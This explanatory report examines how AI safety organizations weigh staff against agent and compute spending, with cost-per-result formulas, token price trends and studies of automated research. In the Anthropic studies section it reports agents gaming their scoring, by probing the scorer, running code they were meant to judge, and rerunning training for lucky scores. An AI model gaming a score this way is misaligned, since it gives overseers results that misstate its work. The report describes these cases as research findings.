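# Trading headcount for compute and API budgets in AI safety organizations

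## What a safety organization's money buys

AI safety organizations study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and look for ways to prevent it. Many are small nonprofits or university groups funded by philanthropic grants. Some test what AI models can do, examine their internal workings or train them to behave differently. Others advise governments or prepare newcomers to enter the field. Until recently, these organizations usually had to hire more people to get more research done.

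AI agents have given safety organizations another way to spend money. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Trading headcount for compute means spending money on agents, or on the computers that run experiments, instead of on salaries. Agents and experiments are different purchases, but they are easy to confuse because budgets often list both as "compute".

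### A ten-person nonprofit with room for one more salary

Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $3 million a year studies whether language models deceive their users. Its ten staff are a director, an operations manager, six researchers and two engineers.

| Item | Annual amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ten staff, at an average loaded cost of $220,000 | $2,200,000 | 73% |
| Experiment compute | $300,000 | 10% |
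| AI labor | $80,000 | 3% |
| Travel, workshops and outside contractors | $200,000 | 7% |
| Uncommitted | $220,000 | 7% |

An employee's loaded cost is their salary plus benefits, payroll tax, office, management and overhead. A researcher with a loaded cost of $220,000 therefore earns a good deal less than that.

The director can spend the uncommitted $220,000 on an eleventh staff member, a researcher, or on agents for the existing staff to direct. A hire takes months to find and more months to become useful, and the salary recurs next year. Spending on agents can start the same afternoon and stop at the end of the month. But agents need someone to set their tasks and check their output, and that work would fall to the six researchers, whose time is already short.

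### People, AI labor and experiment compute

A salary pays for a person's working hours and for judgment about what is worth working on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, offers some evidence of how much that judgment still matters. According to a summary by the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its recent GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, though AI had helped carry them out. Researchers on the earlier pre-training stage had developed some solutions jointly with an agent. One of them thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

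AI labor is research work that AI models or agents do. An organization pays for it by usage or subscription, or receives it as donated access. Providers measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An API (application programming interface) lets an organization's own software send requests to a provider's model, usually for a charge per token. A subscription is a regular fee, often per user, that covers use of a model or agent up to some limit. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026. At that rate, the director's $220,000 would supply one person for about 92 days.

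Experiment compute consists of the GPUs, fine-tuning and model queries that an experiment itself requires, whoever designs it. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, and GPU rental means paying a cloud company to use them, typically by the hour. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change its behavior. A researcher at the example nonprofit might fine-tune a model to lie about one subject and then measure how often a lie detector catches the lies. The experiment needs the altered model whether a person or an agent wrote the training script.

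Grant applications often also use the term "inference budget" for money set aside to run trained models. This budget covers all AI labor and any experiments that consist of sending questions to a model, but not training or fine-tuning. An organization can therefore have a large inference budget and very little AI labor.

Researchers who measure the effect of agents on AI development make the same three-way division. OpenAI lists coding agents, human labor and compute as separate inputs to research, along with data. It also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. iXBT reports that there were 101 answers. They were hypothetical and came from employees of a company that sells the agents, so they are weak evidence about how much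 compute or headcount a charity should trade for agents. They do show that respondents could value agents in terms of compute, and so treated the two as separate inputs.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, divides spending into human time, the cost of running the AI and the cost of experiments to calculate a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much a person and an AI must each spend to achieve the same improvement, and finds the budget at which the two cost the same. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The comparison works only if METR counts all three costs in dollars, because otherwise an agent with low running costs that launches many wasteful experiments could look cheaper than it is.

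### How "compute" mixes two purchases

Published budgets seldom separate AI labor from experiment compute this clearly. *Funders*, the research nonprofit Epoch AI's online list of its major donations, includes a July 2026 grant of $600,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, labeled "Compute budget". The entry doesn't specify whether the money is for running benchmarks, for agents that help Epoch's staff, or for both. METR states that it uses access and tokens donated by AI companies for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so the same donated supply supports both its experiments and its AI labor.

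Experiment compute and AI labor get mixed together because both often come from the same supplier and arrive on the same invoice. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, staff test a new model by giving it six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and they sometimes run it inside a commercial agent product such as Claude Code or Codex. The tokens for those runs are experiment compute because METR is studying the agent's performance. If a METR engineer used the same product to repair the software that launches the runs, those tokens would be AI labor.

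One way to sort such spending is to ask whether the organization would still have to buy it if a person did the work. METR would still need its 1,000 runs, so they count as experiment compute. A careful human engineer could have made the repair, so the tokens for it count as AI labor. The rule is unclear when an organization studies whether agents can do safety research, because the same run may produce both a usable result and a measurement of the agent. Such an organization has to pick a convention and keep to it.

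How much the distinction matters depends on the kind of work. An interpretability group tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, so it must run the model on GPUs where it can record those computations. If the group replaced a researcher with agents, its GPU bill would stay the same, or might grow if the agents tried more variations. A policy group that compares regulations and drafts proposals needs almost no experiment compute, so nearly all of its "compute" budget will be AI labor. Advice to move a tenth of spending from people to compute could mean more GPUs for the interpretability group and more automated drafting for the policy group.

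Combining experiment compute and AI labor in one budget line can mislead a board. The example nonprofit spends $300,000 on experiment compute and $80,000 on AI labor, which together make up nearly 13 percent of its budget. A board member who saw only the $380,000 total might conclude that the organization had already shifted heavily toward AI agents, though AI labor takes less than 3 percent. If the board then cut "compute" to keep a staff position, most of the cut would probably fall on experiments that the researchers need.

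Both of the director's options would cost more than $220,000 once compute for experiments is included. Her six researchers each use about $50,000 of it. A seventh working the same way would need about $50,000 more, and agents that ran experiments would also add to the compute bill. At a policy group of the same size, the extra cost would be close to zero.

### The main kinds of organization

The balance of the three purchases differs across the field:

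- Technical research nonprofits develop and test methods for making models safer or easier to understand, and they need people and experiment compute together.
- Evaluation organizations such as METR measure what models can do and how they might fail, which takes large numbers of model queries.
- University groups do technical or theoretical research with doctoral students and postdocs, often on computers that they share with other groups.
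- Policy and governance groups analyze laws and company practices and advise officials, with little need for GPUs.
- Data and forecasting groups such as Epoch AI collect evidence on the course of AI, and their computing needs rise when they build or run benchmarks.
- Training programs pay stipends to new researchers and may cover the computing for their projects.

AI companies and governments have safety teams too, but those teams draw on far larger parent budgets.

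### Who decides

At a nonprofit, the director usually decides how to divide the budget between staff and compute, within limits that the board and donors set. The director has the most freedom with general support grants, which the organization can spend on any of its work. A university lab head has less freedom, because grant budgets commonly fix how much goes to staff and how much to equipment or services, and taking on a doctoral student is a commitment of several years. The university also adds indirect costs, a percentage of the grant's direct costs that covers its own overhead.

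Program officers, the foundation staff who assess proposals and recommend grants, partly determine whether a safety organization spends its money on staff or compute. When they recommend general support, the director can choose between a salary and agents, but a restricted grant for compute removes that choice.

The AI companies that donate access also have a say, since they decide which models an organization gets and how much it can use them. Much of what they give is credits, which are prepaid or donated usage of a provider's models or cloud and cannot be spent on anything else. METR, which had about 30 people in spring 2026, takes free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and relies mainly on private philanthropy for cash. If a company gave the example nonprofit $220,000 in credits, the director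 could not pay an eleventh salary with them. She could use them for the $80,000 of AI labor she already buys, if that company's models suited the work, and would then have $300,000 of uncommitted cash.

### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents became widely used during 2025, and some businesses soon began to treat them as an alternative to staff. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* quoted Andrew Pignanelli, the founder of a startup in which agents do many of the "jobs". He said that on some days the company spent more on tokens than on salaries, and that one day's bill was $4,000. He was promoting his own business, and the spending doesn't show whether the agents' work was worth the money.

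The most direct current measurement on that point comes from OpenAI, which estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Tasks of this length are a large part of a research engineer's week. An organization that could hand nearly half of them to agents would have good reason to reconsider its next hire.

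The figure needs a heavy discount before a small nonprofit relies on it. OpenAI measured its own products on its own staff's work, and success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. By iXBT's account, the company also cautioned that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so better models may not fully explain the rise since March. At a 46 percent success rate, more than half of the attempts fail, and a person has to find out which. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that tasks must be no longer than about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents to succeed 80 percent of the time, even after he adjusted the data in the agents' favor.

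Models also have trouble with judgment, which matters to the example nonprofit because it would want its eleventh employee to devise new tests for deception. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this weakness may be shrinking.

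In the test closest to the director's situation, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work (Kelly Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capability. Such agents could still be useful to the director, who would be buying help for ten people and not replacing one of them. But her staff would have to supply whatever the agents lacked, so the price of using agents includes those staff hours.

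## Working out what AI labor costs

A director who wants to compare agents with another researcher can use the cost per accepted result, which is all spending on attempts at a task, including human review, divided by the number of results that pass review. A provider's invoice isn't enough for this comparison because it leaves out the hours that staff spend on agents and doesn't separate useful attempts from wasted ones.

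### The formula and a worked example

Cost per accepted result = (T + E + r × w) / p

T is the inference bill for one attempt, and E is the experiment compute it uses. A person spends r hours on the attempt, at a loaded cost of w per hour, and p is the share of attempts that pass review. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. If one attempt in four passes, the organization pays for four attempts, on average, to get one usable result.

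Suppose the example nonprofit wants an agent to build a small test of whether a model lies about its mistakes. Each attempt uses $40 of tokens and $60 of experiment compute. A researcher whose time costs $120 an hour then spends two hours reading the code and checking the results, so an attempt costs $340. If a quarter of attempts pass, each accepted test costs $1,360. The table shows how a few changes to these invented numbers affect that cost.

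| Change | Cost of one attempt | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $340 | 25% | $1,360 |
| Token bill halves | $320 | 25% | $1,280 |
| Tokens are free | $300 | 25% | $1,200 |
| Review time halves | $220 | 25% | $880 |
| Acceptance rate doubles | $340 | 50% | $680 |

Review accounts for $240 of the $340, so cheaper tokens would save little. Even donated credits that covered every token would cut the total by only 12 percent.

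A researcher who needs 20 hours and the same $60 of compute would build the test for $2,460. The agent's cost, $340 divided by p, equals that at an acceptance rate of about 14 percent, or one attempt in seven. Below that rate, the researcher is cheaper. The $2,460 assumes that the researcher's work passes the first time and that nobody checks it. If a colleague spent two hours reviewing it, the researcher's cost would rise to $2,700 and the break-even rate would fall to just under 13 percent.

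Dividing by p also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Agents often fail a task repeatedly for the same reason, and then further attempts only add to the cost. The director could instead allow one attempt and give the task to a researcher if it fails. The expected cost would be $340 plus three-quarters of $2,460, or $2,185. The break-even success rate is still 14 percent, but the saving shrinks from $1,100 to $275.

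Agents need a lot of staff time even when they are the cheaper choice. Each accepted result in the example takes eight hours of review. If the director spent all of her uncommitted $220,000 on tokens and experiment compute at $100 an attempt, she would get 2,200 attempts. Reviewing them would take 4,400 hours, which is more work than two researchers could do in a year.

### A researcher's cost per hour

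Many safety organizations list a salary range in their job advertisements. A director can calculate w by taking the salary she expects to pay within that range, adding the organization's other costs for the employee, and dividing by the hours a person works in a year. Suppose the example nonprofit advertises $140,000 to $180,000 and expects to pay $160,000.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Salary | $160,000 |
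| Employer's payroll tax | $12,000 |
| Health insurance and retirement contributions | $22,000 |
| Office, equipment and software | $10,000 |
| Recruiting, management, accounting and insurance | $16,000 |
| Loaded cost | $220,000 |

Vacation and public holidays leave about 230 working days, or 1,840 hours, so an hour costs about $120. If the other costs scale with salary, the advertised range gives about $105 to $135 an hour.

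That uncertainty has little effect on the choice between a person and an agent, because w appears on both sides of the comparison. The break-even acceptance rate in the example is 14.4 percent at $105 an hour and 13.4 percent at $135. As researchers become more expensive, the rate falls toward 10 percent, the ratio of two review hours to 20 working hours. A director who is unsure what her staff cost can therefore still learn a lot by comparing hours.

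New hires cost more per useful hour than existing staff. If the eleventh researcher took three months to become productive, they would work about 1,380 useful hours in the first year, at $159 each. The 20-hour task would then cost about $3,250, and agents reviewed by existing staff would be cheaper at any acceptance rate above about 10.5 percent.

At a university, the standard benefits rate replaces the payroll tax and insurance lines, and indirect costs replace most of the last two lines. If the university also charges indirect costs on cloud and API bills, T and E rise by the indirect cost rate.

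### Measuring the other terms in a pilot

The organization has to measure the remaining terms in its own work. It can do this in a pilot of a few weeks if staff choose tasks they would have done anyway and record every attempt, including the ones they abandon.

T comes from the provider's usage log or the invoice. A total token count isn't enough, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. An agent rereads its files and earlier steps each time it acts, and this repeated text, called cached input, is much cheaper than new input or the text the model writes, called output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a breakdown for coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At the model's lowest reasoning setting, cached input made up 90 percent of tokens but 27 percent of the cost, while output made up less than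 4 percent of tokens and 54 percent of the cost. Multiplying the total token count by the output price would overestimate that bill about fifteenfold. For a flat subscription, a director can divide the monthly fee by the number of attempts it covered.

E should be recorded separately from T. If the agents use one API key and the experiments they launch use another, the invoice will list their charges separately. GPU time should be tagged by attempt.

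r should include all the human time that an attempt takes, not just the final check. At OpenAI, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully over six months in 2026, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one intervention from a researcher. Time spent writing the instructions counts too, though it may pay for itself. On one of the five tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents at the lowest reasoning setting succeeded 47 percent of the time when they got only the original bug report, while attempts with a more structured description succeeded almost every time. The other four tasks were mostly too easy to show much difference. In the nonprofit's example, an extra hour spent once on better instructions would pay for itself with the first accepted result if it raised acceptance from 25 to 28 percent.

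Review time can grow faster than a director expects. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University describe giving groups of coding agents a broad topic and telling them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

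Automatic checks can reduce r. If software tests rejected half of the nonprofit's attempts before a researcher saw them, and rejected only bad ones, the cost per accepted result would fall to $880. But tests can't replace a person's judgment of whether an experiment answers the question. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published papers and compared their conclusions with the papers' findings. One paper had measured racial bias in medical AI by removing every sign of race from patients' notes and then adding back a single label. All four agents instead added racial labels to notes that still contained other clues, so their code could run perfectly and still give a misleading answer. Most errors across the benchmark came from planning the research or drawing conclusions from it, and a reviewer needs time to find these.

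p depends on who decides what to accept. According to METR's *Notes*, the organization's page of short research updates, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. If half of the nonprofit's attempts passed automatic tests and its researchers accepted half of those, the true acceptance rate would be 25 percent. A director who counted every passed test as a success would calculate a price of $680, half the real one.

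Small pilots give very rough estimates of p. If five of 20 attempts pass, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent. At $340 an attempt, an accepted result could then cost from about $700 to $3,900, which is too wide a range to tell whether the agent is cheaper than the person, at $2,460. With 20 passes in 80 attempts, the interval narrows to about 16 to 36 percent and the cost to between about $950 and $2,100, entirely below the person's cost. The larger pilot would cost $27,200, including review time, so it makes sense only for work the organization expects to repeat many times.

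Repeating the same task matters as well as trying different ones. Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times on every task. On a task about whether models know when they are being tested, Claude Code scored 66.7 out of 100 on average with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Anyone who saw only one of these runs would have misjudged its reliability.

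On some tasks no attempt passes, as in Hong's trial at Epoch AI, where no model met the standard for an employee. The formula then gives no price, and a person is the only option. Other tasks, such as making a lie detector more accurate, have no clear line between passing and failing. For these, a director can compare costs at an equal score, as METR does, by choosing the score she needs and recording what it costs to reach it with an agent and with a person.

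### Why bills can rise while tokens get cheaper

An organization's inference bill is the price per token times the number of tokens per attempt times the number of attempts. Token prices have fallen, but estimates of how fast vary widely because researchers hold different things constant.

Epoch AI used six benchmarks to measure how quickly the price per token fell over three years for models that reached a given score. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last.

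Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a job if newer models use many more tokens to do it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. It found that the cost of reaching a given score in science and mathematics fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming problems are closest to the work a safety organization might give an agent, was similar but so uncertain that the cost may not have fallen at all. Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

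Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market, whereas Epoch and Gundlach's team had concentrated on the cheapest models at a given capability level. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability estimate built from thousands of benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent, but Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. Almost all of the decline came from new, more capable models arriving at similar prices. Individual models hardly became cheaper after release, so an organization that kept using the same model would have saved very little.

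Zhu's data don't establish that prices fell for whole tasks. They also don't refute Epoch AI's estimate of a faster decline, published in September 2026 in an article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye with a 13-fold annual fall in its headline. Zhu explains that his figures for tokens per task come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

| Source | Price measured | Held constant | Change per year |
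|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, original estimate | One token | Benchmark score | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark | Nothing: always the best model | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completing a task | Level of performance | 13 times cheaper |
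| Zhu | One token, across the market | Estimated capability | About 1.7 times cheaper |

The right row depends on whether an organization needs the newest model. If last year's best model could already sort transcripts well enough, the nonprofit can switch to a cheaper model of the same quality and may save a great deal. If its researchers always want the newest model for designing experiments, the third row is the better guide. Prices can also change sharply within a few months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, an index of token prices fell from above $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. A three-year grant budget based on either price would probably be wrong.

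### Longer tasks need more tokens

Organizations also spend more as they give agents bigger jobs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. The comparison, in *More compute, more capability*, covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. Tokens grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by 1.6 to 2.

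The institute's summary is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. The increase from an hour to a week is steeper than the institute's own exponent implies. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so token use should grow 13-fold to 40-fold, from five million to between 65 million and 200 million. Some projects do use far more. The institute cites a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program that would have taken an engineer weeks. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $1,000, though the newest models can cost several times as much. Token use varies widely around the trend, and the institute has tested the trend only on software and cybersecurity, so a policy group can't assume that its reports follow the same pattern.

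Because the exponent is at most 1, an agent's token bill grows no faster than a person's wages as tasks get longer. An analysis by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, is consistent with this. It counted an AI's success only if the AI cost less than a fixed fraction of what a person would, with limits from a quarter down to one thirty-second. The length of task that AIs could complete half the time grew about as fast under these limits as without them. The analysis also found that AIs were less likely to succeed at longer tasks, but their successes were more likely to be cheap. The estimate relies on fitted curves and leaves out the human review that made up most of the nonprofit's cost. Still, it suggests that a growing token bill may only mean that agents are doing larger pieces of work, so the growth alone isn't a reason to cut back.

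A low token limit can be a false economy for the same reason. AISI found that about 8 percent of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents could use 10 million tokens or more. In the nonprofit's example, doubling the token bill to $80 would raise the cost of an attempt to $380, but the extra cost would be covered if acceptance rose from 25 to 28 percent. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

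### What heavy users spend

The best public figures for AI labor in research come from OpenAI. In September 2026 it reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, published the company's chart of the median and described it as close to zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. By October the median was about $2,400.

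OpenAI doesn't pay those prices because it runs its own models. Its figures also count people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. A safety organization would pay the list price unless a provider donated access. At 230 working days a year, the August median comes to $138,000, the October median to $552,000, and $7,000 a day to $1.6 million.

Much of the increase came from people running several agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also found that the heaviest 1 percent of people at the company using its agent software on a given day in June regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work. These figures don't measure how much of the output researchers accepted, and neither does a price per agent-hour, which Anthropic used in its experiments with research agents.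 Agents with a low hourly price can still be expensive if few of their results pass review.

Single research tasks can cost far less than these daily totals. Wang and colleagues tested agents from August 2025 and reported total API costs of $2.21 for OpenAI's Codex and $12.67 for Claude Code. Claude Code recovered slightly more of the published findings, scoring 46.7 out of 100 against Codex's 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $10.74 and scored 37.9 using a model from the same family as Codex's. Codex was cheaper mainly because it took fewer steps, so the choice of agent software can matter as much as the price of the model. The API costs exclude the eight-GPU machine the agents ran on and anyone's time to check the conclusions.

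The nonprofit's $80,000 for AI labor comes to $10,000 a year for each of its eight researchers and engineers, or about $43 per working day. Matching OpenAI's October median for all eight would cost $4.4 million, more than the organization's entire budget, and would produce far more work than eight people could review. Some companies have discovered such limits only after spending the money. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro. A director who has measured r in a pilot can work out a limit in advance. If her eight technical staff each spent ten hours a week reviewing agents' work, they could check 40 attempts a week at two hours each. At $40 of tokens per attempt, that would cost $73,600 over 46 working weeks, close to the $80,000 she already spends.

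## Testing whether a small team with a large inference budget can match a larger staff

The cost per accepted result covers only one kind of task at a time. Before the director of the example nonprofit decides against hiring a seventh researcher, she needs to know whether ten people with $220,000 of extra AI labor would produce research as good as eleven people. The published tests don't compare whole teams. The closest ones give agents a problem that researchers have also worked on, and the agents' results depend heavily on whether a computer can score the answer.

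### Nine agents and two researchers on one scored problem

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two of these tests in 2026, both from its Fellows Program. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues looked for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

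The weak model labeled pairs of chat replies according to which reply was better, and the strong model learned from those imperfect labels. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a training method achieved:

Score = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

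Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At the example nonprofit's rate of $120 an hour, the two researchers' time would cost $13,440 if they worked eight hours a day, not counting compute for their experiments. The agents therefore cost somewhat more than the researchers and recovered about four times as much of the gap.

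Some of the conditions favored the agents. They could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. They could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server and keep whatever happened to score well. The $18,000 does not include the time Wen and colleagues spent building the task and removing shortcuts from it.

People also gave the search some of its direction by assigning each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow also did worse.

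The winning method worked less well on data the agents hadn't used to develop it. It scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, which was still double the human baseline for programming. Another of the agents' best methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring, so the result doesn't rule out that such methods can transfer.

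The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On the programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of judging it from the weak model's labels, as they were supposed to. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. But someone still had to build the score beforehand and check the methods afterward.

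### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, moved from one problem to ten. Each was a way a model can misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train the behavior out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

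Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if a method left even one benchmark unimproved. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's skill in mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

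Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities.

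An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would use $960 of inference per failure, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $22 in the weak-to-strong study included GPU time and the $4 does not, so agents did not necessarily become five times cheaper.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison because the agents could improve their ideas after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' reported result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is because the scores are noisy. Frontier labs may also employ researchers with more time and stronger incentives than the 28 who took part. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and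 people refine what the agents find.

The researchers' ideas didn't help as starting points either, since 30 runs that began from one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A director would therefore gain little on this type of problem by hiring someone mainly to suggest training methods.

The agents' methods held up better on new tests than those in the weak-to-strong study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations, where an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke the bad behavior, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. But when agents worked against only one benchmark, their gains didn't generalize, so the results depended on people having assembled several good benchmarks.

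The check on the models' other abilities used only 200 or 300 questions per subject, so it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. An organization that wanted to recommend one of these methods to a developer would first need to run a larger test and look for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, the agent had rerun the same training in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 methods was among the reported results.

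Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set produced a model that scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had optimized for that audit, so the 65 percent score may be too high. A nonprofit couldn't repeat the experiment without access to a company's unreleased model.

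### Open-ended questions, where a larger budget didn't help

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a numerical score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent each paper's main question and asked the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade what it wrote.

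One paper, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about how language models take on personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and separate credit for GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had relied on small or hand-picked datasets and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support.

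The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human graders later made. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither went back to try a different approach.

A larger budget would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents stopped before spending half of their API credit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. This experiment does not support the idea that a team can make up for missing research judgment with a large inference budget.

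The evidence is weak in other ways. There were only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues add that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design.

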